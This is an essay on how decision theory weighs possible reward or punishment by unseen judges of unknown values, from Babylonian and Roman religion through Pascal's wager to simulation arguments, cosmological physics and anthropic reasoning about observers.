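# How to weigh possible punishment by unseen judges whose values are unknown

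## The decision problem and how decision theory sets it up

An agent may suspect that some being it cannot observe will reward or punish it for its actions, without knowing what that being approves of. For most of history the suspected beings were gods. More recent candidates include distant civilisations and simulators, who would be running the agent's world as a computer program. The only reason to believe in these newer candidates may be an argument from physics or probability. The problem belongs partly to the philosophy of religion and partly to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the facts. Here, a "judge" is any possible being, not observed by the agent, that could reward or punish the agent for its conduct. The judge's "criterion" is the rule by which it does so.

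The Babylonian poem *Ludlul bēl nēmeqi* ("I will praise the lord of wisdom") contains an early statement of the problem. The Database of Religious History's *Ludlul Bel Nemeqi* (2023) dates the poem between the reign of a king it names, about 1301–1277 BCE, and the earliest Assyrian copies, from the ninth or eighth century BCE. Its unknown author was very likely a scholar and professional exorcist. The narrator suffers bad luck and then a wasting disease. In Benjamin Foster's translation, which accompanies SOAS's *The Poem of the Righteous Sufferer (Ludlul bēl nēmeqi), Tablet II*, he prays to his god and goddess but gets no answer, and a diviner, a dream priest and an incantation priest all fail to help. He looks like a man who skipped the holy days and swore casually by his god, though he habitually prayed and sacrificed and taught others to do the same. He concludes that "What seems good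 to oneself could be an offence to a god", and that the reverse may also be true.

This man believes that the gods exist and that they punish. He even has evidence about their criterion, because he was punished after a life of piety, but he still cannot infer the rule from it. Noegel (2016), in *Suffering Ambiguity in Ludlul bēl nēmeqi*, takes the poem's message to be that one must extol the god Marduk because nobody can fully comprehend his will. According to the opening hymn, even the other gods cannot comprehend it. Noegel also finds double meanings in the hymn. In his reading, a line usually translated as saying that Marduk assigns guilt can equally mean that he delays it, so a worshipper could not predict which to expect.

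The Romans had a practical way to handle a narrower doubt, about which god they were dealing with. Cato's farming manual, quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *Prayer and Sacrifice to Accompany Tree Cutting* (2009), tells a farmer who wants to thin a sacred grove to sacrifice a pig and address the grove's owner as "god or goddess". The prayer also asks that the rite be valid whether the farmer does the work himself or has someone else do it. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (English translation 1927), describes the same caution after earthquakes. The authorities decreed a holy day but did not name the god, for fear that a wrong name would involve the people in a false observance. If anyone desecrated the day, they offered a victim to "either the god or goddess" because, as Varro explained, it was uncertain which deity had caused the earthquake. One of the Gifford Lectures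 notes that the formula also occurs in the ritual of the Arval Brothers, a Roman priesthood. Another, *Ritual of the Ius Divinum*, attributes the habit to a practical people's rule of keeping to the safe side when knowledge is imperfect.

The farmer had a safe option because he assumed that whoever owned the grove would accept a pig. He was unsure only how to address the owner. If one possible owner had wanted a pig and another had considered pig's blood a pollution, no wording could have satisfied both.

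### Acts, judges, criteria and sanctions

The general problem has four parts: the acts open to the agent, the range of judges that might exist, each judge's criterion, and each judge's sanction. The criterion sorts the acts into those the judge rewards, those it punishes and those it ignores. The sanction is the reward or punishment the judge would impose.

The agent may therefore not know whether a judge exists and can reach it, what the judge wants, or how severe the judge will be. The Babylonian sufferer was sure of his gods and felt their punishment in his body, but did not know what they wanted. The Roman farmer thought he knew what was wanted but was unsure who the owner was. An agent is worse off than either if all it has is a physical argument, meaning an argument for judges based on cosmology, physics or the counting of observers and not on any trace of the judges themselves. Such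 an argument might make the agent fairly confident that a judge exists but give it no information about what the judge wants or how severe it will be.

To combine the three kinds of ignorance, decision theory attaches numbers to them. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* uses the older term "subjective probability". A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and the standard rule is to choose the act for which this sum is highest. For an agent facing possible judges the sum looks like this:

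EU(a) = v(a) + Σ pⱼ × mⱼ × cⱼ(a)

Here v(a) is what the act a is worth to the agent if no judge intervenes. The sum runs over the possible judges: pⱼ is the credence that judge j exists and can reach the agent, mⱼ is the size of its sanction, and cⱼ(a) is 1 if the judge rewards the act, −1 if it punishes it and 0 if it does not care. (A more careful version would let a judge's punishments differ in size from its rewards.)

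Because the three factors multiply, the expected sanction can be small even when one or two of them are large. Suppose an agent is certain that a judge exists and will either reward or punish an act by 1,000 units, and thinks the two equally likely. The expected sanction is ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 0, so the judge makes no difference to the decision, however likely it is to exist and however powerful it is. If the agent instead thinks reward 51 per cent likely and punishment 49 per cent, the expected sanction is 20 units, which may be more than the agent ordinarily has at stake.

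Some choices need no credences. One act dominates another if it turns out at least as well however the world is, and better in at least one case. The prayer over the grove is an example:

| | The owner is a god | The owner is a goddess |
|---|---|---|
| Pray to a god | valid prayer | false observance |
| Pray to a goddess | false observance | valid prayer |
| Pray to "god or goddess" | valid prayer | valid prayer |

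The last row dominates the other two, so the farmer does not need to estimate how many groves belong to goddesses. But he must assume that no deity takes offence at the vague address.

### Pascal's wager with a finite reward

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued in his *Pensées* that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that He does. This is the best-known application of decision theory to an unseen judge, and nearly the first application of it to anything. Pascal never finished the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Ian Hacking, reports that the passage survives on two sheets that Pascal covered with handwriting in all directions. Any tidy version is therefore partly a reconstruction. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes three arguments in the passage.

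The opening argument uses no probabilities. If God exists, someone who wagers for Him gains everything and someone who wagers against Him ends in misery. If God does not exist, both are left with the status quo. Wagering for God therefore dominates wagering against Him. It also has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls superdominance, meaning that its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of the alternative. An act can dominate without superdominating. For example, an act with a utility of −5 if a judge exists and 3 if none does dominates one with utilities of −10 and 2, yet its worst outcome is far below the other's best. The difference matters if the choice itself could affect which state the agent ends up in, because dominance reasoning can then mislead unless the act also superdominates.

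The argument has two gaps. First, a strict atheist, with credence 0 in God, has no reason to be moved by it. Second, Pascal's imagined opponent protests that he "may perhaps wager too much". A religious life requires sacrifices, which are a loss if God does not exist. Once the table includes this loss, wagering for God no longer dominates, and the agent needs credences to decide.

Pascal calculates the value of the wager in lives. He supposes that God is as likely to exist as not, and that the agent stakes its only life. If the prize were two lives, the expected return would be ½ × 2 = 1, equal to the stake, and the agent could either wager or refuse. If it were three, the return would be ½ × 3 = 1.5, and refusing would be imprudent. The weak point is the probability of one half, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". The Stanford entry notes that a lottery ticket also either wins or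 loses, and nobody concludes that its chance of winning is one half. The same objection applies to an agent that knows nothing of a judge's criterion and therefore assigns one half to reward and one half to punishment.

The calculation works with any credence p. Let c be the cost of complying with the judge, R the reward for doing so and L the loss from punishment for ignoring it:

| | The judge exists | No judge exists |
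|---|---|---|
| Comply | R − c | −c |
| Ignore | −L | 0 |

Complying has an expected utility of pR − c, and ignoring has an expected utility of −pL. Complying is better when p(R + L) is greater than c.

Suppose complying has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1,000 if the judge exists, and there is no punishment for ignoring the judge. Complying is then better only if the agent's credence that the judge exists is above one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, complying is worth 9 and ignoring is worth 0. At one in ten thousand, complying is worth −0.9, so ignoring is better. If ignoring the judge also carries a punishment of 19,000, ignoring is worth −1.9 at one in ten thousand, and complying becomes the better choice even though the agent has learned nothing new about whether the judge exists. A punishment for ignoring the judge favors complying exactly as much as a reward of the same size.

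### Pascal's wager with an infinite reward

In the argument that usually goes by the name of Pascal's wager, the reward is an eternity of happiness, and its utility is infinite. The other three outcomes have finite values, whatever they are:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity, and so is infinity plus any finite number. The expected utility of wagering for God is therefore ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞. The expected utility of wagering against God is f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite.

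The size of the credence no longer matters. One in ten and one in a trillion lead to the same choice, provided that p is above zero and not infinitesimal (smaller than every positive real number). The agent only has to ask whether it may rule the judge out altogether, whereas with finite stakes it has to ask how good the evidence for a judge is. An infinite punishment has the same effect. If f₂ is −∞, as some readers think Pascal meant by "misery", wagering for God is the better choice even when the reward is finite. Some philosophers deny that infinite utility makes sense, and others have tried to repair its arithmetic.

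Franklin's *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* traces reasoning like Pascal's back to the Christian apologist Arnobius, about 300 CE, and finds that large finite stakes are enough in later versions of the argument. In 1638, William Chillingworth asked who would not spend a penny on any little hope of gaining a hundred thousand pounds. At 240 pence to the pound, that bet is worth taking at any chance better than one in 24 million. Antoine Sirmond, a Jesuit writing a year earlier, focused on punishment and came closest to the case of a feared and unknown judge. He argued that a sensible man would endure a pinprick for a quarter of an hour rather than risk a torment without limit.

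### What the wager assumes about the judge's criterion

Pascal's table has a single column for the case where a judge exists, and in that column God rewards those who wager for Him and does not reward the rest. One credence therefore covers two claims, that the judge exists and that it wants this particular thing. An agent that knows only that a judge may exist has to estimate the two separately. If the agent gives a credence of one in a hundred to there being a judge, and thinks that only one such judge in twenty would reward the act, then its credence that the act will be rewarded is one in two thousand.

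The table is also correct only if the judge applies its rule in certain ways. The judge has to apply the same rule to everyone, but J. L. Mackie pointed out that God might have predestined some people for salvation whatever they do. The judge also has to treat the two acts differently. A forgiving God, of the kind Nicholas Rescher considered, might give infinite happiness to people who wagered either way, and then the choice would make no difference. Finally, the agent's motive must not matter to the judge. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* cites William James for the suggestion that God might withhold the infinite reward from people who seek belief for mercenary reasons. That worry is a problem for any reasoning of this type, since the judge might disapprove of the calculation itself.

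Even Pascal's own church disagreed about the criterion for salvation. According to Franklin, Jesuits such as Sirmond held that good works done with a good intention might be enough, so wagering against God might also lead to an infinite reward. Pascal belonged to the stricter Jansenist party and had to ridicule the Jesuit view to keep that possibility out of his decision table. Other religions widen the disagreement, which is the starting point for the many-gods objection that Pascal's reasoning supports rival judges with incompatible criteria equally well.

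Franklin thinks philosophers give too much weight to invented alternatives. A safety engineer at a nuclear plant plans for risks supported by some evidence and leaves out those that are merely conceivable. Franklin thinks an agent's credences should be their own but based on the available evidence, and that a hypothesis with no grounds at all should get zero. Its credence can rise above zero if someone finds "a half-way reasonable argument" for it.

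This advice is sensible for gods invented as philosophical examples. It helps less with judges posited on the basis of a physical argument, because the argument may pass Franklin's test for existence without supporting any particular criterion. The agent then cannot give every criterion zero credence, because if the judge exists, it has some attitude to the act, even if that attitude is indifference, and the agent's credences in the possible attitudes must add up to one.

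### Avoiding punishment and owing obedience

Pascal gave prudential reasons to believe in God, meaning reasons of self-interest, whereas earlier arguments had offered evidence that God exists. A separate moral question is whether the agent has a duty to follow a judge's wishes. A robber with a gun gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over a wallet, but no duty to do so. A judge that can inflict enormous punishments might give people the same kind of reason to obey without creating a duty.

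Critics of the wager have often confused the prudential question with the moral one. Voltaire found talk of winnings and losses indecent for so grave a subject. Franklin answers that a person's motives for accepting a conclusion do not affect whether the argument for it is valid, and he is right about that. Still, an agent that cares about acting decently can count an act's wrongness as part of v(a), the act's value apart from any judge, and so may refuse an order that an indifferent agent would follow. The following sections address the prudential question and take up the moral one only where an argument connects them, as it would if someone showed that the wishes of a powerful enough judge help determine what is right.

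For the prudential question, the formula suggests an order in which to work. The agent first estimates the probability that a judge exists and can punish it, because the other steps matter only if that probability is above zero. It then asks what such a judge would want. The size of the punishment comes third, because it only magnifies whatever difference between the options the judge's criterion creates. Next the agent weighs judges with opposite wishes against each other. Up to this point it has treated the judges as fixed regardless of its choice, and it must drop that assumption for judges that predict its behavior or bargain with it. If it cannot justify any credences, expected utility gives no answer, and it has to look for rules that don't require them, such as dominance.

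## Estimating whether an unseen judge exists and can reach you

A physical argument may make it likely that a judge exists but leave it doubtful that the judge can do anything to the agent. The two questions therefore need separate estimates, although pⱼ in the formula above covers both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom collects most of the physical arguments for existence in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", his name for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of everything that exists. Its members could include simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines and gods. Apart from religion, his main grounds are the simulation argument, the size of the universe and physical theories that imply many universes.

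### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, assumes that a computer running the right program would produce conscious experience. A civilisation with far more computing power than ours could then simulate histories like its own past, including people who think and feel as we do. If such civilisations run many of these simulations, most people with experiences like ours are simulated.

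The calculation is short. Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the necessary capacity and use it, and let N be the average number of simulations that each of those civilisations runs. Suppose that every simulation contains about as many people as the original history, and call that number H. Then for each original history of H people there are on average p × N × H simulated people, and the simulated fraction of all such people is

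f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, and each of those runs a million, then pN = 1,000 and f is about 0.999. The result depends only on the product of p and N:

| p | N | pN | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, summarises them: advanced civilisations do not exist, they could run such simulations but do not, or we are almost surely in one. The first two possibilities make p very small.

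The agent doesn't know p or N, so it can't simply take 0.999 as its credence that it is simulated. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.2 to the first row of the table and 0.8 to the possibility that nobody ever runs such simulations. Its credence that it is simulated is then 0.2 × 0.999 + 0.8 × 0, or about 0.2. This result depends almost entirely on the agent's guess about what advanced civilisations do, and the exact value of N hardly matters once it is large. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has defended a probability on the order of 20 per cent.

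The argument also needs a step from the fraction to the credence. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) quotes an example from the philosopher John Leslie that supports this step. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. You have an emerald but do not know which century you live in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the earlier century, three people win and five thousand lose, so the later century is the sensible bet. In the same way, if f is 0.999 and everyone with experiences like ours bets on being unsimulated, 999 in every thousand lose.

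Some people doubt that a simulated person should count as much as an unsimulated one. If a mind's weight depends on the energy its computation uses, efficient simulations count for less. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) answers with an example in which each simulation is a million times more energy-efficient than a human brain, but there are a billion simulations. Together, the simulated minds have a thousand times the weight of the original, so the conclusion still holds. It would fail if the efficiency discount were larger than the number of simulations.

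### Which observations the argument may use

Leslie's bet is sensible because people can't tell which century they are in by looking at their emerald. The simulation argument similarly assumes that we can't tell whether we are simulated, and several philosophers have asked whether that is true.

If historians of the distant future simulated the twenty-first century a million times, but everyone in their simulations spoke Esperanto, an English speaker who knew this could be confident that she was not in one of those simulations, however many there were. Now suppose the historians get the languages right but have no record of how the mugs stood on her kitchen shelf. According to her own picture of the world, only the original person ever sees the mugs in that order, so she can conclude that she is that person and not a simulated one.

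The mug case has the same structure as the language case, even though settling the matter with mugs feels like cheating. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why language may count as evidence when mugs may not. Calling the mugs a trivial detail isn't enough, because the question is whether they distinguish the agent from the simulated people, and given what the agent believes, they do.

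In the better defence, the agent no longer takes one picture of its world for granted. It should also consider similarly structured worlds in which a program generates those same mugs in that same order. If it believes that worlds like its own usually produce a great many simulations with arbitrary household details, it has no obvious reason to think these alternatives much less likely than the world it first assumed. The argument then works, but it depends on the agent's prior credences, those it had before looking at the evidence, rather than on a headcount within a world it already accepts. There is no agreed rule for how similar the alternative worlds have to be or how much credence they deserve, and a careless rule would admit any story that posits enough copies of the agent.

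Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, finds a related problem in the evidence for N. The argument depends on what we know about the physical limits of computation, but also on the premise that our evidence is useless for deciding whether we are simulated. If an agent may not trust the evidence that it has physical hands, it is odd to let it trust the evidence about what physical computers can do. Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that the evidence is good if we are not simulated, and that if we are, the conclusion is true anyway. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't supply a number, because if we are simulated, our physics is whatever the simulators chose to show us and tells us little about how many simulations they can run.

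### Whether anyone could afford the computation

Two papers published in 2025 argued that the simulation hypothesis conflicts with physics. One of them, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025), starts from the principle that storing and processing information takes energy. According to the holographic principle, the most information a region can contain depends on its surface area, at roughly one bit for each patch of the smallest physically meaningful size (the Planck scale). Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. Vazza uses these two relations to estimate the energy needed for three simulations.

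The most ambitious simulation covers the observable universe down to the Planck scale. Storing its data would take far more energy than the observable universe contains. Simulating only the Earth at the same resolution would require converting the mass of a typical globular cluster, a dense ball of stars, into energy just to begin. Each further time step would take roughly as much energy again.

Vazza then lowers the resolution to the coarsest level he thinks consistent with experiments. He sets that level using high-energy neutrinos, which pass through the whole planet and which the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects. Starting this simulation would take about as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might well have. But even if the computer were a black hole, the fastest one that known physics permits, each simulated second would take a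 geologically long time. Adding processors would not help, because each would get a smaller share of the energy and run proportionally slower.

Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. They argue there, and in an essay called *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, that Vazza estimated the requirements of the wrong kind of simulation. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level was "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. He proposed simulating only enough that the people inside wouldn't notice irregularities. The simulation could leave out the interior of the Earth and fill in microscopic details when somebody looked. According to the same essay, Bostrom repeats this in his 2025 list of answers to common questions, saying that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point".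 A 2026 preprint by other researchers, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, also proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers need them.

Vazza had anticipated this, and argues that if many people share one consistent world and do experiments in it, the simulator soon has to model the planet in fine detail. Edge and Brown call that an assertion, and they seem to be right about the neutrinos. A simulator only has to make the detector give readings that fit with other readings, without following each neutrino through thousands of kilometres of rock. That could still take a lot of computing power, since physicists check their results against each other in ways that are hard to foresee, but Vazza's figures do not measure how much. After the commentary appeared, Vazza (2026) wrote in a social media post that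 he stood by his position.

Two of Vazza's concessions matter more than this dispute to an agent worried about a judge. He accepts that a simulation of a single person's brain, with everything else a detailed hallucination, faces no obvious limit of this kind. A judge that wants to test one agent needs to simulate only that agent. He also accepts that the simulators may live in a universe with different physics. He generated random universes by varying six constants, including the expansion rate, over 20 orders of magnitude each, and looked for ones where someone could run the low-resolution Earth fast enough with modest power. He found some, but their constants are far from ours. If the simulators' laws are entirely different, he thinks we can no more work them out than the characters in Pac-Man could discover gravity.

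This second concession gives the simulation hypothesis only limited help. Different physics would remove Vazza's limits, but it would also remove the estimates of computing power that made a large N plausible. The agent would then have almost no basis for choosing N.

### Whether a computer could run the universe at all

The other 2025 paper, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues), treats a complete theory of physics as a formal system, a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Faizal and colleagues hold that some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes. In their view, a full account of nature therefore needs a source of truth that no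 algorithm can supply. They add one to the theory and claim that nature realises it. Since any simulation runs on an algorithm, they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a preprint he wrote as a personal project, Redden (2025) objects that this confuses proving facts about a process with running it. His example is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down, but any laptop can compute the pattern one step at a time. The universe would be beyond simulation only if getting from one state to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and physicists have no evidence that it does.

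Redden's distinction also counters the physical examples in the original paper. Faizal and colleagues note, for instance, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. This is a question about the system's behavior over unlimited time, whereas a simulator only has to calculate what the particles do next.

They also cite J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can grasp truths no computer can reach. This would be a more serious objection if it were true, because no program could then reproduce a human mind, and the simulation argument would fail at its initial assumption that computers can have experiences like ours. The dispute therefore depends on a much older one about minds and machines, and the undecidability of physical questions adds little to it. An agent that rejects the Lucas–Penrose argument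 has no reason to lower its credence in simulators much because of this paper.

### Large universes and multiverses

A judge might be a civilisation that arose elsewhere in space rather than a simulator, and a bigger space offers more chances for one to arise. According to Bostrom, if the universe is flat or open, looks the same everywhere on the largest scales, and does not loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. He thinks astronomical observation supports an infinite or immensely large universe.

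A finite universe can give nearly the same result. Suppose a region the size of our observable universe has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an advanced civilisation. If there are ten million such regions, all independent, the chance that none produces one is about (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or roughly 0.00005. An agent can therefore be almost certain that such a civilisation exists somewhere, even if its own region very probably lacks one.

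Bostrom considers it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that other civilisations exist in the observable universe. Vidal and colleagues point out that a civilisation travelling steadily at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed our galaxy about 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Some scientists have inferred from the absence of visitors that we are alone. The review rejects this inference because people have hardly begun to search systematically for traces. Searches for galaxies whose light or waste heat would reveal engineering on a galactic scale have found no promising candidates. This is evidence against the most conspicuous kind of civilisation, but little evidence against quiet ones.

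Other theories suggest that there are many universes. Some versions of cosmic inflation, the very rapid early expansion that many cosmologists accept, predict a vast or infinite number of them. String theory seems to allow a vast number of stable states of empty space, each with its own physics, and each might correspond to a universe. These theories make it more likely that advanced civilisations exist somewhere, for the same reason that a large universe does. The physics of other universes might also permit things that ours rules out, so Vazza's energy limits might not apply there.

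A larger universe does not by itself make the agent more likely to be simulated, because it multiplies the numbers of simulated and unsimulated people by the same factor and leaves the fraction f unchanged. But it does make it hard to believe that p is exactly zero, since among enough civilisations some will probably run simulations. In an infinite universe both groups are infinite and their ratio is undefined, so the agent has to estimate f over larger and larger finite regions and hope that the estimates converge.

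The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is harder to assess. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Some branches surely contain other advanced civilisations. But each branch has a weight, which plays the role of probability in ordinary quantum mechanics, and the branches with those civilisations might have very little weight.

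Bostrom gives an example in which many-worlds does change an agent's credence that it is simulated. A fair quantum coin determines whether a simulator comes into existence and produces vast numbers of simulations. Suppose the simulator would produce 1,000 copies of our history, in addition to the original, which exists either way. If there is only one world, the agent's credence that it is simulated is about one half, because there is a 50% chance that no simulator exists. This assumes that the agent does not favor hypotheses just because they contain more observers. If many-worlds is true, both outcomes happen, each with weight ½. The simulated histories have a total weight of ½ × 1,000 = 500, and the original history has a weight of ½ + ½ = 1, because it occurs in both outcomes. The credence is then 500/501, or about 0.998.

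Bostrom adds that the expected number of simulated copies, weighted by branch, is the same in both cases. Someone who evaluates outcomes impersonally may therefore have no immediate reason to act differently. The example matters more to an agent asking what will happen to it in particular.

### How counting observers changes the estimates

The parenthetical remark above concerns a dispute about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's own existence favors hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. Suppose an agent thinks two theories are equally likely, one implying a billion observers and the other a trillion. Under SIA, it weights each theory by its number of observers, so the second becomes a thousand times as likely as the first, with a credence of about 0.999.

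In Bostrom's coin example, SIA raises the single-world credence to the many-worlds figure. The outcome with the simulator contains 1,001 histories and the other contains one, so the agent favors the simulator outcome by 1,001 to 1. Its credence that it is in one of the 1,000 simulated histories is 1,000/1,002, or 0.998. An agent that accepts SIA can therefore take simulators seriously without first settling the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

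SIA can also overwhelm the evidence. If a theory has a prior credence of one in a million but implies a trillion times as many observers as its rival, SIA makes it a million times more likely than the rival before any astronomical evidence is considered. Some people consider this a good reason to reject SIA, and some theories of observer-based reasoning don't use it.

The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Pereira quotes Bostrom's definition: one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's "reference class". The reference class is the group of observers the agent reasons as if it could have been. SSA favors theories in which observers like the agent make up a large share of the class, not theories that simply have more observers.

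This can count against powerful judges. Suppose world A contains 100 human-like observers, world B contains the same 100 along with 9,900 superintelligences, and the agent starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely. It then takes into account that it is human-like:

| Rule | Calculation | Credence in world B |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with all observers in the class | 0.01 / (1 + 0.01) | about 0.01 |
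| SSA, with only human-like observers in the class | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| SIA | 100 / (100 + 100) | 0.5 |

In the first row, a random observer in world B has only a 1 per cent chance of being human-like, so the fact that the agent is human-like is strong evidence against B. In the last row, SIA first multiplies the odds of B over A by 100, because B has 100 times as many observers. The agent's discovery that it is human-like then divides those odds by 100.

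Pereira uses reasoning like that in the first row to argue that superintelligent AI will probably not come to dominate the universe's conscious experience. He thinks the argument also casts doubt on there being many superintelligent aliens. He counts moments of experience, weighting each by the size of the mind that has it. Without such weighting, humans would already be highly atypical, because other animals vastly outnumber them. His conclusion depends on superintelligences being conscious and belonging in the same class as humans. It is also compatible with a few powerful judges existing, because the argument only casts doubt on such judges having most of the universe's conscious experience.

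The last two rows show a difference between kinds of judge. Under SIA, our existence doesn't make superintelligences who merely exist alongside us any more likely. It makes simulators much more likely, because they create more observers in our situation. It also makes larger universes, and the judges in them, more likely, because larger universes contain more planets like ours.

### From existence to punishment

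Even certainty that a judge exists would not show that the agent has anything to fear. The judge must also observe the agent, be able to affect it, and care about the act in question. The chance that all of this is true is a product:

P(judge exists) × P(it observes the agent) × P(it can affect the agent) × P(it cares about the act)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The first three make up pⱼ in the previous section's formula. The fourth is the chance that the judge is not indifferent, whether it would reward the act or punish it.

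In an example with invented figures, the chance that simulators exist is 0.2, and the chance that they observe individuals if they exist is 0.5. The third factor is 1, assuming that anyone who runs the program can change what happens in it. If one such simulator in a hundred cares about this particular act, the product is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A sanction would then have to be about a thousand times as great as the burden of complying to outweigh it, even if the agent knew whether the simulator favored or opposed the act.

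Each of these figures could easily be too high. Bostrom observes that a simulation's purpose might require the simulator not to interfere. If that were true of half of all simulations, the product would fall to 0.0005. The simulation argument is also strongest when N is very large, and a civilisation that runs a million simulations of billions of people is unlikely to watch each person closely. Automatic monitoring could make up for this, but only if someone in that civilisation wanted it.

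In an infinite universe, it may be practically certain that a civilisation exists beyond our cosmic horizon, the distance past which the expansion of space prevents any signal from reaching us. But its direct reach is zero, so the whole product is zero, and adding more such civilisations doesn't change that. A civilisation a billion light years away could observe our part of space only as it was a billion years ago, and any response to what somebody does today would arrive at least two billion years later.

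Bostrom describes ways a judge might have influence where it has no direct control. It might rule a place the agent cares about, and treat that place well or badly according to a model of how the agent behaves. Or the agent might come within the judge's reach later. An advanced civilisation could make contact with a less advanced one, people could build a superintelligence that becomes part of the cosmic host, or a restriction on interfering could lapse, as in religions where God judges a soul only after death. The table adds these routes to the direct ones.

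| Possible judge | Does it exist? | Can it observe the agent? | Can it affect the agent directly? | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Perhaps; Bostrom has defended about 0.2 | Yes, if it looks | Yes, unless it has reason not to interfere | Acts once the restriction lapses |
| Civilisation in our galaxy | Unknown | Possibly, with a delay of up to about 100,000 years | Only by coming here or sending something | Later contact with the agent's civilisation |
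| Civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon or in another universe | Nearly certain if space is infinite | No, but it may model agents of this kind | No | Treatment of places it controls and the agent cares about |
| Civilisation in another quantum branch | Nearly certain if many-worlds is true | No, but it may model agents of this kind | No | The same, discounted if its branch has little weight |
| God | Depends on religious evidence | Usually assumed | Usually assumed | Judgment after death |
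| Superintelligence that people build later | Uncertain, and partly up to us | Through surviving records | Only if the agent is still there | Brings its makers within the host's reach |

The last row differs from the others because people's actions help determine whether the judge ever exists. For the other rows, the agent can treat the judge's existence as fixed and consider only how to act.

A civilisation beyond the horizon can influence the agent only through modelling, which adds further conditions. The civilisation has to think of agents like this one and predict them well enough to tell compliance from defiance. It also has to control something the agent values. The agent must take the arrangement into account when it decides, or the civilisation's policy won't affect what it does. Such a civilisation can threaten many things that matter to an agent that cares about the welfare of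 people everywhere. If the agent cares only about what happens to itself and its neighbours, the civilisation has nothing to threaten it with, unless the civilisation also runs simulations and the agent is in one of them.

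## Estimating what an unseen judge would want

An agent that believes in simulators or distant civilisations on physical grounds has no scripture and no record of whom these judges have rewarded. It still needs a probability for each possible value of cⱼ(a), judge j's attitude to act a. It could treat every criterion as equally likely. It could also reason from why anyone would run a simulation, from norms that advanced civilisations might share, or from the possibility that simulators are themselves simulated.

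### Giving every criterion the same probability

The economist John Maynard Keynes used the name "principle of indifference" for the rule that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favor any of them. He saw that it can lead to contradictions. Norton's *Problems for Probability* gives Keynes's example of a book whose cover you have never seen. You have no more reason to think it red than not red, so the probability of red is one half. The same reasoning gives one half for black and one half for blue. These probabilities add up to 1.5, but the cover can have only one of these colors, so the total can't exceed 1.

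The same thing happens with judges. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to give a tenth of its income to the poor, and any judge that cares about the gift would reward or punish it by 1,200 units. The agent lists the possibilities and makes them equally likely:

| Possibilities on the list | Reward | Punish | Ignore | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge rewards, punishes or ignores the gift | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
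| It rewards kindness, rewards sacrifice, punishes interference with self-reliance, or ignores the gift | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +300 |
| The same four, plus a judge that punishes showing off and one that wants the poor left alone for study | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −200 |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the agent thought of more motives but learned nothing about any judge. An agent with a morbid imagination would end up more afraid than one with a cheerful imagination.

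One repair is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible before assigning them equal probabilities. With two tossed coins, for example, "one head" covers two of the four equally likely cases, so its probability is one half, not one third. Norton points out that this method works here because we know how coin tossing works. If we know only that two coins are on display, they may belong to a collector who wants to show both sides, in which case one head and one tail is very likely. Judges' criteria are more like the coins on display, since nobody knows how judges come to have them.

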